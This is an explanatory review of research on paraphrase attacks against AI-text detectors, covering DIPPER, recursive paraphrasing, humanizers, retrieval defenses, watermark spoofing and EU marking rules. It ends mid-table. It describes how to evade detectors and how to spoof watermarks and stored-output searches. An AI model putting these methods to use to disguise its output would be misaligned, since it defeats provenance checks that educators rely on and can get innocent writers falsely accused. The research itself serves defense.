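# Paraphrase attacks on AI text detectors and the retrieval-based defense

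## Detectors in early 2023 and the DIPPER paraphrase attack

An AI text detector is a program that judges whether a language model or a person wrote a text. Demand from schools and universities grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The obvious way to evade a detector is to reword the text before anyone checks it. A paraphrase attack automates this by using a second model to rewrite the first model's output so that it keeps its meaning but the detector no longer flags it.

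Krishna, Song and colleagues presented *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. They built an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser, DIPPER, used it to rewrite the output of three language models, and measured how much of the rewritten text five detectors still caught. The detectors missed much of it, though some had missed most AI text even before it was paraphrased. They also proposed a defense in which an AI provider stores everything its model writes and checks suspect text against the store.

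### How the detectors worked

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one by scoring every token in their vocabulary. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in those choices. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed using the previous token to seed a random number generator, which picks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green", and adding a small bonus to each green token's score. The bonus tips the choice toward green when many words would fit, but changes almost nothing when only one does, as with "Obama" after "Barack". A program that knows the seeding rule can later rebuild the green lists and count the green tokens in a text without access to the model, but only whoever runs the model can add the watermark.

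Likelihood tests do not need such cooperation. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that a model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability function. Small edits to that text usually make it less probable, while small edits to a person's text can make it more or less probable. DetectGPT therefore makes slightly altered copies of a passage, averages their log probability under the suspected source model, and subtracts that average from the original's log probability. A large difference suggests that the model wrote the passage. GPTZero, a commercial tool that Edward Tian launched in January 2023, used a related method. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian describes a score based on perplexity (how unlikely a language model finds the words) and burstiness (how much perplexity varies across the document).

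The remaining approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples. OpenAI did this by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and that people could evade it by editing the text. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

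### Where to put the cut-off

Each of these methods produces a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI-written. Lowering the cut-off raises both the detection rate, which is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that it flags.

At a university, false positives hurt students. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software, advertised a 1% false positive rate for the AI detector it launched in April 2023. Vanderbilt University disabled the detector. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) notes that, at that rate, about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022 could have been falsely flagged.

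Researchers at the time mostly reported AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks AI text above human text over all possible cut-offs, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Mitchell and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95, up from 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind, on fake news articles from one 20-billion-parameter model. But AUROC includes impractical cut-offs, such as those that would wrongly flag half of the human texts. Krishna and colleagues instead set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of the human texts in their test, and reported the detection rate there. They thought even 1% was probably too high for real use.

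For the watermark, the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. If g of a text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give. Take an invented passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. A writer who knows nothing of the green lists will hit green about 50 times, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the watermarked passage has 110 green tokens, z is about 9.8, and luck is out of the question. Now suppose a paraphraser rewrites the passage, keeps it at 200 tokens, and leaves 62 green ones. That is still 12 more than chance, but z has dropped to about 2.0. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a cut-off of about 2.33, or 65 green tokens, so the text passes as human.

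Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who invented the watermark, used a much stricter cut-off of z > 4, at which only about 3 in 100,000 human texts would be flagged. The invented passage would need 75 green tokens to be flagged at this cut-off. The watermark's detection rates after paraphrasing would presumably have been lower there than at the 1% standard.

### How Krishna and colleagues trained DIPPER

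Most paraphrasing models then worked on single sentences. In a survey of 25 papers from 2018 to 2022, Krishna and colleagues found only three whose models could accept more than one sentence, and none whose models used the surrounding text when rewriting. An attacker disguising a 300-word answer wants a model that can handle several sentences together, use the surrounding text, and give some control over how heavily it rewrites.

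Training such a model requires many pairs of paragraphs in which competent writers express the same content in different words, and literary translation supplies them. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) had introduced PAR3, a dataset drawn from public-domain novels in 19 source languages, with at least two human English translations of every source paragraph. PAR3 was built for machine translation research, but Krishna and colleagues treated two translations of the same paragraph as paraphrases of each other.

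Their own illustration uses the French novel *The Nun*. Call the two English versions of a paragraph p and q.

1. An alignment algorithm matches the sentences of p to those of q by similarity of meaning. Translators split sentences differently, so the match need not be one to one: here the second sentence of p goes with the second of q, and the third sentence of p goes with the third and fourth of q.
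2. The program selects that stretch and shuffles the sentences from q, so that they now run third, fourth, second.
3. It compares the shuffled sentences with the matching part of p and computes two control codes. L, for lexical diversity, comes from how many words the two versions share. O, for order diversity, comes from how far the shared words appear in the same sequence. Both go onto a scale of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where L = 20 means that roughly a fifth of the words differ.
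4. The model receives the two codes, the shuffled sentences from q, and the sentences of p that stand before and after the gap. It has to produce the missing sentences of p.

The shuffling matters because two translators of the same paragraph rarely reorder it much. Without shuffling, the training data would contain few examples of moved content, and O would have little effect. By training on 6.3 million pairs, the model learns how much change each code value stands for, so a user can set L and O to get a lighter or heavier rewrite.

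Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter text-to-text model from Google, on 64 of Google's TPU chips in 6 to 12 hours. They also trained a version without the surrounding text to test whether context helped. At L = 60 and O = 60, GPT-3.5 assigned the context-aware paraphrase the lower (better) perplexity 71% of the time.

### What the attack did to detection

The researchers tested DIPPER on text from three language models: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-13B (13 billion) and text-davinci-003, a 175-billion-parameter member of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Each model continued two-sentence prompts from Wikipedia and answered "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Each task had about 3,000 prompts, each paired with a human-written text for setting the detectors' cut-offs. The AI texts were 300 tokens long before paraphrasing. DIPPER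 rewrote each one once, three sentences at a time, and the researchers then trimmed the original, the paraphrase and the human text to equal length.

The five detectors were the watermark, DetectGPT, GPTZero, OpenAI's classifier and RankGen. RankGen is an earlier model that scores how well a passage continues a prompt, and it was not trained as a detector. The table gives the percentage of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia continuations that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

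| Detector | No paraphrase | L = 20 | L = 40 | L = 60 | L = 60, O = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100.0 | 97.1 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 57.2 |
| DetectGPT | 70.3 | 28.7 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| GPTZero | 13.9 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| RankGen | 13.5 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 28.5 |

DetectGPT's drop from 70.3% to 4.6% is the attack's clearest success, because this detector had worked before paraphrasing. Most of the drop came at the mildest setting, which changed about a fifth of the words. This fits how the test works. Once another model has chosen some of the words, the passage is no longer at a peak of GPT2-XL's probability function, so the small edits DetectGPT makes no longer reliably lower its probability.

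GPTZero detected only 13.9% of AI texts before paraphrasing, so its drop to 1.2% is less dramatic than it looks as a ratio. After the attack, it flagged paraphrased AI text about as often as human text, which is no better than guessing.

The results for OpenAI's classifier only partly support the paper's general claim that paraphrasing significantly lowers detection across models, tasks and detectors, with RankGen as the only stated exception. The classifier's detection rate roughly halved on GPT-3.5's Wikipedia continuations, from 30.0% to 15.6%. On GPT-3.5's answers to questions, it fell only from 40.5% to 38.1% at the strongest setting and rose to 43.1% at the two mildest. OpenAI had trained the classifier on text from 34 different models, so it may have learned traits that DIPPER's own prose shares, though nobody tested that. Krishna and colleagues give a more likely explanation for RankGen's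 rise, that the paraphrases continue the prompts less well than the originals did.

At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT caught almost none of GPT-3.5's output even before paraphrasing (2% of the Wikipedia continuations and 1% of the answers). To show any effect, Krishna and colleagues raised the false positive rate to 20% for this pairing, which they tested on only 100 to 200 texts. Paraphrasing then lowered the detection rate on Wikipedia prompts from 26.5% to 4.5%. Random flagging would have caught 20%, so DetectGPT was barely better than chance before paraphrasing, and afterward it flagged the paraphrases less often than human texts.

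Some of these misses are arguably not failures. The watermark and DetectGPT test whether one particular model wrote a text, and after paraphrasing, strictly speaking, a different model did. Krishna and colleagues grant that this argument has merit, but reply that these were the only detectors with decent accuracy, and that a detector is of little use if it stops working when someone rewords the text. The argument doesn't apply to GPTZero or OpenAI's classifier, which are meant to detect AI text in general, because DIPPER is an AI model too.

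Krishna and colleagues also limited the attacker in their test. Someone who can query a detector could generate several paraphrases and keep one that passes, but they excluded this attack because it assumes access to the detector. They also excluded recursive paraphrasing, where the model paraphrases its own paraphrase, because they expected the meaning to drift too far.

### Why the watermark held up best

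At the strongest paraphrasing setting, watermark detection still identified 57.2% of GPT2-XL's continuations and 52.8% of OPT-13B's, and results on question answering were similar. Krishna and colleagues report no watermark figures for GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

A paraphrase that changes 60% of the words still carries over names, stock phrases and stretches nobody would think to reword, and wherever two neighbouring tokens survive together, so does the color of the second. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, published that June as a follow-up to their original proposal, made this the center of their reply. Paraphrasing dilutes the watermark, they argued, so the right question is how much text a detector needs. If green tokens turn up a fraction ε more often than chance, the expected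 length at which z reaches a given cut-off is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ).

In the invented passage above, the paraphrase has 62 green tokens where chance gives 50, so ε = 0.24. At 200 tokens it escaped detection, but with the same rate of green tokens, a text of about 280 tokens would reach the 1% cut-off, and one of about 830 would reach z = 4.

Their experiments roughly support the formula. With watermarked text from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, attacks by DIPPER and GPT-3.5 cut AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15 at around 200 tokens, from above 0.999. By 600 tokens, AUROC was back above 0.9. However, these results come from the watermark's own inventors and use the measure that Krishna and colleagues had warned against, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still miss many texts at a 1% false positive rate. Still, the point about length seems right, so the 57.2% applies to passages of 300 tokens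 or less, and a long essay would be harder to disguise than a forum post.

### Whether the meaning survived

A paraphrase attack is of little use if it garbles the text, so it matters whether DIPPER preserves meaning. Krishna and colleagues checked this with an automatic similarity score and human raters.

The automatic score, P-SP, averages the word representations in each text and compares the two averages. Unrelated paragraphs from the same novel score 0.09, while two human translations of the same paragraph score 0.76 on average. Krishna and colleagues therefore counted a paraphrase as "meaning approximately preserved" if it scored above 0.76. At the strongest setting, 94.3% of the paraphrases of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia continuations did so. For GPT-3.5, the share was 88.4%.

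The similarity threshold is reasonable for checking topic and general content. It is an average over human translation pairs, so many of those pairs must fall below it, and DIPPER's paraphrases mostly stay closer to their source than one translator's version does to another's. But the threshold is a weak check on facts, because the score averages over a whole passage and one changed name or number hardly affects it.

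Human raters are better placed to catch such things, and they did. Three native English speakers who work as teachers or editors rated 60 pairs of original and paraphrase on a five-point scale. Over 80% of the ratings were 4 or 5, though a 4 allows for differences "in some minor factual details". One paraphrase turned a sentence about moving the stairway of the Great Pyramid of Cholula into one about moving the whole pyramid, and got a 3. Another, about the video game character Sonic, replaced some of his abilities with invented ones and got a 2.

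Quality also fell as the rewriting got heavier. The share of 4s and 5s was 95.0% at L = 20, 78.3% at L = 40 and 70.0% at L = 60. At L = 60, only 28.3% of ratings were 5s. The researchers kept O at 0 to save money, so no human rated the L = 60, O = 60 setting that produced the paper's most quoted detection figures. If the trend continues, the share of 4s and 5s there would be below 70%.

All three raters gave the same rating for only 17 of the 60 pairs (28.3%), and their ratings differed by a single point for another 60%. A split between 4 and 5 does not affect the "over 80%" figure, but a split between 3 and 4 can, because the figure depends on whether a rating is at least 4. With 20 pairs per setting, the study supports the claim that DIPPER usually keeps the gist, but only weakly supports anything stronger. A student or journalist relying on the output would have to reread it for errors.

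### How the 2023 figures have aged

These results date from 2023, and newer models and tools have since replaced the ones tested. GPT2-XL was already four years old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that text-davinci-003 would be unavailable from 4 January 2024. According to Tian, GPTZero replaced its perplexity-and-burstiness method with a deep-learning detector in autumn 2023, so the version that scored 13.9% no longer exists. The results may not apply to later commercial detectors trained on rewritten text.

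DIPPER remains a standard stress test, with mixed results. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), an October retest on nine detectors, found that DIPPER paraphrasing raised AUROC for five of them. The paraphraser seems to add detectable patterns of its own instead of removing the first model's. Yet all nine detectors caught fewer AI texts at a fixed cut-off. For Binoculars, a likelihood test newer than DetectGPT, AUROC rose by 0.081 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. This kind of divergence led Krishna and colleagues to fix the false positive rate. A month later, *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) still found DIPPER effective against the detectors it tested, none of which relied on a watermark.

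## Detection by searching a provider's stored outputs, and the attacks on it

Rewording weakens the statistical patterns that watermark detectors and likelihood tests measure. Krishna and colleagues proposed searching a provider's stored outputs for similar content instead. This search can still match a paraphrased text, because a useful paraphrase keeps most of the original's meaning.

### How the search works

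Retrieval-based detection has four steps.

1. The provider saves each output and encodes it, which means converting it into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its content.
2. When someone submits a suspect text, the provider encodes that text in the same way.
3. A program compares the new vector with every stored one and keeps the highest similarity it finds.
4. If that similarity is above a threshold, the provider answers that its model wrote the text.

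An exact copy of a stored output scores 1, the maximum, while a paraphrase scores lower and passes as human-written if its score falls below the threshold.

Krishna and colleagues tried two search methods. P-SP compares averaged word representations, so it can match two texts that use different words for the same thing. The researchers had also used it to check DIPPER's paraphrases. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Raw BM25 scores are hard to compare between queries, so the researchers used BM25 only to find the best match. They then scored that match by F1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1.

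Suppose a suspect text of 100 words shares 60 of them with a stored text of 110 words. The shared words make up 60/100 of one text and 60/110 of the other, and F1 combines the two fractions:

F1 = 2 × 60 / (100 + 110) ≈ 0.57.

Word order plays no part in this, so an attacker gains nothing by moving sentences around.

Whether 0.57 counts as a match depends on the threshold, which depends on the size of the store. Each human text gets the score of its best match, so every added output is another chance for an accidental match. As a made-up example, if each stored text independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold against an unrelated human text, a store of 3,000 would wrongly flag about 0.3% of human texts, and a store of 15 million would flag nearly all of them. To restore a false positive rate of 1%, the provider has to raise the threshold, and it then misses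 paraphrases that score between the old threshold and the new one.

### Detection rates and costs

The table gives the percentage of DIPPER's strongest paraphrases (L = 60, O = 60) that the search detected at a 1% false positive rate. The texts are answers to the Reddit questions.

| Store | Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers from the same model | BM25 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
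| 3,000 answers from the same model | P-SP | 87.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| 9,000 answers from all three models | BM25 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| 9,000 answers from all three models | P-SP | 75.4 | 76.4 | 84.6 |

The best competing detector caught 55.8% of the GPT2-XL paraphrases, 51.4% of the OPT-13B paraphrases and 38.1% of the GPT-3.5 paraphrases. The comparison is fairly demanding because the human texts used to set the threshold answered the same questions as the stored AI texts. BM25 probably did better than P-SP because paraphrasing tends to leave names and technical terms unchanged, and BM25 gives these rare words extra weight. P-SP's performance also dropped more than BM25's when the store held three AI answers to each question instead of one.

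A store of 9,000 texts is tiny, so Krishna and colleagues also tested two larger ones. One held 15 million outputs from a Google T5 model that they had fine-tuned on public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, and the other held 15 million from a T5 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. As each store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrases detected with BM25 fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for Gutenberg and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia.

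Detection also depends on the length of the query. In a store of 2 million outputs, BM25 caught under 25% of paraphrases when the query was cut to 20 tokens, and the detection rate did not level off until about 50 tokens.

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 TB a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. They assumed 2 billion visits a month with 500 tokens of output each, or a trillion tokens in total. Searching 15 million texts took one second on a 14-core processor, so they expected a search of one month's output to take about 130 seconds on the same machine and far less on a provider's own hardware.

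The cost looks manageable, but accuracy is less certain, because 2 billion texts is over 130 times the largest store Krishna and colleagues tested. If every 15-fold increase lowered accuracy as much as the step from 1 million to 15 million did, the search would catch roughly 95% of Gutenberg paraphrases but only about 63% of Wikipedia ones. This extrapolation is crude, and a better search method might catch more. A teacher could also limit the search to the weeks when students were working on an assignment, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, leaving fewer texts to search. But this wouldn't help with the many students who had asked the same model about the same essay question.

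### Recursive paraphrasing

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tried recursive paraphrasing, which Krishna and colleagues had not tested. In the January 2025 version of their paper, they stored 1,000 news-style passages from the language model OPT-1.3B and paraphrased each with DIPPER up to five times in succession. The search still caught almost all of them after one round, but after five rounds its accuracy was below 60%, even though the store was small.

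Watermarks fared worse. For 300-token passages from a watermarked OPT-13B, one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Two rounds lowered it to below 50%, and five rounds, which took about 36 seconds per passage, lowered it to below 20%. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that detection may survive paraphrasing better in longer texts, as the watermark's inventors had argued.

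Sadasivan and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight, and report that raters gave 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases, averaged over all five rounds, a 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the content. In the fifth round the share was 61.4%, and another 17.5% of the ratings were 2s, meaning that the paraphrase was on the same topic but had lost most of the information. No first-round paraphrase got a 2. The size of the decline is uncertain because the study covered only 20 passages and the share of 4s and 5s varied between rounds, reaching 80.0% in the fourth.

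The researchers also checked whether a language model could still answer questions from the paraphrased passages. Its score fell only from 97% to 95.5% after five rounds of DIPPER. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their prompt gave the model the correct answer and asked only whether that answer matched the passage.

Their own examples show that paraphrasing can change or remove facts. One source passage describes a Welsh charity's work with former prisoners in 2014–15. By the fifth round of paraphrasing, the year is 2015–16 and a sentence about a change in housing law is missing. In another example, the source says surgeons removed a boy's appendix, but the paraphrase says they removed "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths." Such errors would probably matter to a student, though they might not matter to someone producing spam.

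In their 2023 survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues asked whether a text that the search fails to match after five rounds of paraphrasing has evaded detection or no longer means the same thing. If its meaning has changed, the failure to match is arguably correct. Roughly 40% of the passages escaped the search, and 38.6% of the fifth-round ratings were 3 or lower, which fits either explanation. However, the raters saw watermarked passages from OPT-13B, not the OPT-1.3B passages that escaped, so settling the question would require rating the escaped passages.

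Krishna and colleagues propose safeguards against attackers who keep rewriting a text until it passes. Only the provider can run the search, so it can limit the number of queries, admit only vetted users such as teachers, and watch for someone submitting one version after another. These safeguards work against attackers who need to see the scores. Sadasivan and colleagues tested such an attack, which picks the lowest-scoring of the five versions, and it cut accuracy to about 50%. But the safeguards don't stop the main attack, which paraphrases the text five times without ever querying the detector.

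### Spoofing

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested spoofing, which means making a detector flag text that a person wrote. Spoofing a stored-output search takes one ordinary request. Someone who has a student's essay, perhaps a hostile teacher, asks the model to paraphrase it, and the provider stores the paraphrase. When anyone later submits the student's original, the search finds a close match and reports the essay as AI-written. This worked every time in their experiments.

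An attacker can also spoof a watermark, but this takes far more work. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times to estimate which words its watermark favored after each of 181 common words. They then built a tool that helps a person write with the favored words.

None of Krishna and colleagues' replies addresses spoofing. Rate limits and vetting restrict access to the detector, but a spoofer needs access only to the model, and the person who later runs the check may be a vetted teacher acting in good faith. Their suggestion to search prompts and outputs together, meant to catch users who generate an essay in small pieces, could make spoofing easier. A student's essay pasted into a prompt would then be an exact match, unless the provider tracked which part the user had supplied.

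With such records, a provider could at least see that the essay came from outside. The date filter might also help by excluding any paraphrase made after the essay was submitted. But if the provider returned only a yes or no, neither would protect a student whose roommate paraphrased the essay a week before the student handed it in.

### Whether the theoretical limit applies

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection has a limit that no better design can remove. Their proof uses the total variation distance (TV) between M, the distribution of AI texts, and H, the distribution of human texts:

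TV(M, H) = max over E of |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|,

where E can be any set of texts. In words, take the set on which the two distributions differ most, and TV is the gap between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that fall into it. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

At any given cut-off, a detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate and false positive rate are the shares of AI and human texts in that set, so they can differ by at most TV. The detection rate therefore can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, and of course it can't exceed 1. The area under that ceiling gives the bound:

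AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A more useful limit for a school is that a detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. For a detector to catch 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, TV has to be at least 0.89.

The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2 by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups, and the estimates fell as the models grew. But grouping words can hide differences between two distributions but can't create them, so the true distances may be much larger and may not follow the same trend.

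The survey by Ghosal and colleagues also describes a counterargument from Chakraborty and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the survey. Human and AI text become easier to tell apart when a detector has several independent texts from the same source. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so halving the distance quadruples the number. Collecting enough texts may be realistic for a social media account, but Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a teacher usually has one essay.

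Krishna and colleagues reply that their search "directly contradicts" the theorem, because it depends on a lookup and not on how well the model writes. The search does depend on a lookup, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Once the store is fixed, the search is a function that assigns a number to each text, and the theorem covers every such function. The search can still work well within the theorem's bound. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, so that TV between everything it might write and everything people might write is 0, and the provider has saved 1,000 of its long answers. The AI texts to catch now come from those 1,000, and the chance that a person would independently write one of them word for word is practically nil. TV between the saved answers and human writing is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows near-perfect detection.

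Better models don't defeat the search, although the theorem still applies to it. As paraphrases move further from the stored text, they start to overlap with what a person might write on the same subject, so the total variation distance (TV) falls and the theorem's limit on detection falls with it. In the extreme case, a person and a paraphraser express the same content in equally human wording, and searching stored outputs can't establish which of them wrote a given text.

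### Other limits, and a hybrid method

A provider can search only its own outputs, so a text from one company's model passes a rival's check. Outputs from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't saved in any central store. Watermarks have a similar weakness, since someone running a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. The search can also flag famous human-written texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, if a model has recited them. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to catch such cases.

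Privacy problems are harder to fix, because even a yes-or-no answer lets a user submit a guess and learn whether the model has written something similar for someone else. Krishna and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the matching text, vetting users and removing private details. But if the match is hidden, a student accused of using AI can't check or dispute it.

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, which an attacker could use to remove the stored outputs. Krishna and colleagues believe detection could justify refusing such requests, for example because the records might be used in legal claims, but they cite no ruling that supports this. Ghosal and colleagues are more cautious and expect the method to be usable only in some jurisdictions.

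*SEFD* (He, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2024) is designed to work without a complete store of outputs. It adds texts flagged by an ordinary detector to a pool, then gives a higher score to later texts that resemble one in the pool. Starting from an empty pool and at a 1% false positive rate, this raised watermark detection of paraphrased GPT2-XL answers from 61.7% to 90.7%. DetectGPT's detection rate rose from 8.7% to 25.9% on the same paraphrases but fell from 58.5% to 54.6% on unparaphrased text.

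The method assumes that the original always arrives before its paraphrase, and He and colleagues ordered their test data that way. This order could occur on a forum where bots post many versions of the same message. If a student submits only the paraphrase, the pool has no original to match it against.

### What providers have adopted

As of early December 2026, no major provider appears to offer a public service that searches its stored text outputs. Krishna and colleagues expected government pressure to push companies to offer one. Governments have since applied pressure, but they have favored watermarks.

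Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that helps companies comply. The final code calls for signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and makes fingerprinting and internal logging optional, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The first draft had required them "where necessary". The law firm PLMJ notes that, under the code, logging is considered better suited to text than fingerprinting, but not sufficient on its own.

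The drafters of the EU AI code knew that text watermarks have weaknesses. PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026) reports that the code accepts lower reliability for shorter texts and lets providers restrict text detection to verified experts, much as Krishna and colleagues had proposed for their search. The code also requires providers to delete any text submitted for checking, but that rule wouldn't prevent them from storing and searching their models' own outputs.

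About 190 organizations have signed the code, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. Signing is a change of course for OpenAI. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year but had held it back amid internal disagreement. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

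Anthropic's policy describes two kinds of mark, a watermark and signed metadata for files, as the United Nations University points out. Neither is a search of past outputs. Claude's watermark works by steering word choice, like the 2023 one, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, and that access to the detection service is limited for now.

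Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) reports that the watermark can survive some editing. That is a much weaker claim than saying it survives a paraphraser, and there seem to be no published detection rates for Claude's watermark after paraphrasing.

The watermark also doesn't establish who wrote a text, which is the problem that makes spoofing possible. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a company that drafts its own press release and uses Claude only to tidy or translate it could end up with a document that carries an AI mark.

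## Commercial detectors trained on rewritten text, 2023 to 2025

Companies that sell AI detectors usually have neither a model provider's stored outputs nor the key to its watermark, so they judge a text by its wording. In early 2023, paraphrasing defeated most of their detectors. Over the next two years, some companies added rewritten AI text to their training data, and the better detectors became much harder to evade.

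### Fourteen tools in spring 2023

In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues ran 54 texts through 14 detectors between March and May of that year. Twelve of the detectors were open to the public, and the other two, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck, were commercial systems whose makers knew about the test. Humans wrote 18 of the texts, nine of which were then machine-translated into English. ChatGPT wrote the other 36. Of these, 18 were unaltered, nine were edited by a person, and nine were paraphrased by the researchers with QuillBot, an online tool.

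When only confident correct answers are counted, the tools recognized about two-thirds of the unaltered ChatGPT texts, 30% of the edited ones and 15% of the paraphrased ones. Scoring hesitant answers more generously raises the figure for paraphrased texts to 22% or 31%, depending on the method. The paper's text gives 26%, which seems to be the average of those two. Turnitin performed best overall but confidently caught only two of the nine paraphrased texts, compared with 17 of the 18 unaltered ones.

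GPTZero, the apparent exception, passed only one of the nine paraphrased texts as human. But it also flagged nine of the 18 human-written texts as at least partly AI, so its result mostly reflects a tendency to flag text of any kind. Nine paraphrased texts are too few to give reliable percentages, but the drop appeared in nearly every tool.

### Training a detector against a paraphraser

One remedy is to train the detector on paraphrased text. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) also trained a paraphraser at the same time, so that the detector was continually trained on rewrites aimed at its current weaknesses.

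1. A language model reads the first 30 tokens of each of 160,000 human-written web documents and continues them, which gives an AI text to pair with each human one.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the AI texts. The detector gives each rewrite a score D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a person wrote it, and reinforcement learning pushes the paraphraser toward rewrites with a high D.
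3. The detector then trains on human texts h, AI texts m and paraphrases p, adjusting itself to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

L = −log D(h) − ½ log(1 − D(m)) − ½ log(1 − D(p)).

4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts.

The loss weights each AI text by one half because every human text comes with two AI texts. A paraphrase that fools the detector into a score of 0.9 adds about 1.15 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds only about 0.05, so the detector learns most from the paraphrases it mistakes for human writing.

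Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on text from eight language models, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as a paraphraser that RADAR had never trained against. RADAR's average AUROC was 0.856 on the original AI text and 0.857 on the paraphrases. Of the other detectors, the best on the original text used a statistic based on how highly a language model ranks each word. Its AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.426 on the paraphrases, which is worse than chance, meaning it tended to rate the paraphrases as more human than the human texts. No detector besides RADAR scored above 0.651 on the paraphrases.

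RADAR's AUROC was steady, but its error rates on student essays were too high for use in schools. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) reports that RADAR wrongly flagged 51.87% of the human essays at its default cut-off. With the cut-off set to allow 5% false positives, it caught only 3.33% of the AI essays. RADAR was trained on web documents, which may explain part of the failure.

### Humanizers as training data

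Three researchers at Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, wrote *DAMAGE*, so they were testing competitors' products alongside their own. They examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, including DIPPER, and sorted them into three tiers by how fluent and faithful the output was. Eight made the top tier. The worst seven often produced garbled sentences, and some added invented citations or stray rows of question marks.

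Even top-tier humanizers usually made the writing worse. GPT-4o judged the humanized passage more fluent and coherent than the original only 26.0% of the time for the top tier and 2.67% for the bottom tier.

Masrour and colleagues then trained two versions of a detector built on a 12-billion-parameter language model, one of them with a small amount of output from top-tier humanizers in its training data. They ran both human and AI essays through the humanizers and kept the label "human" on the human ones, so that the detector would not learn to treat any trace of a humanizer as proof of AI authorship. The table gives their results on academic essays, in percent.

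| Detector | AI text caught at 5% false positives | Humanized AI text caught at 5% false positives | Humanized AI text caught at default cut-off | False positives at default cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.73 | 60.04 | 34.53 | 1.47 |
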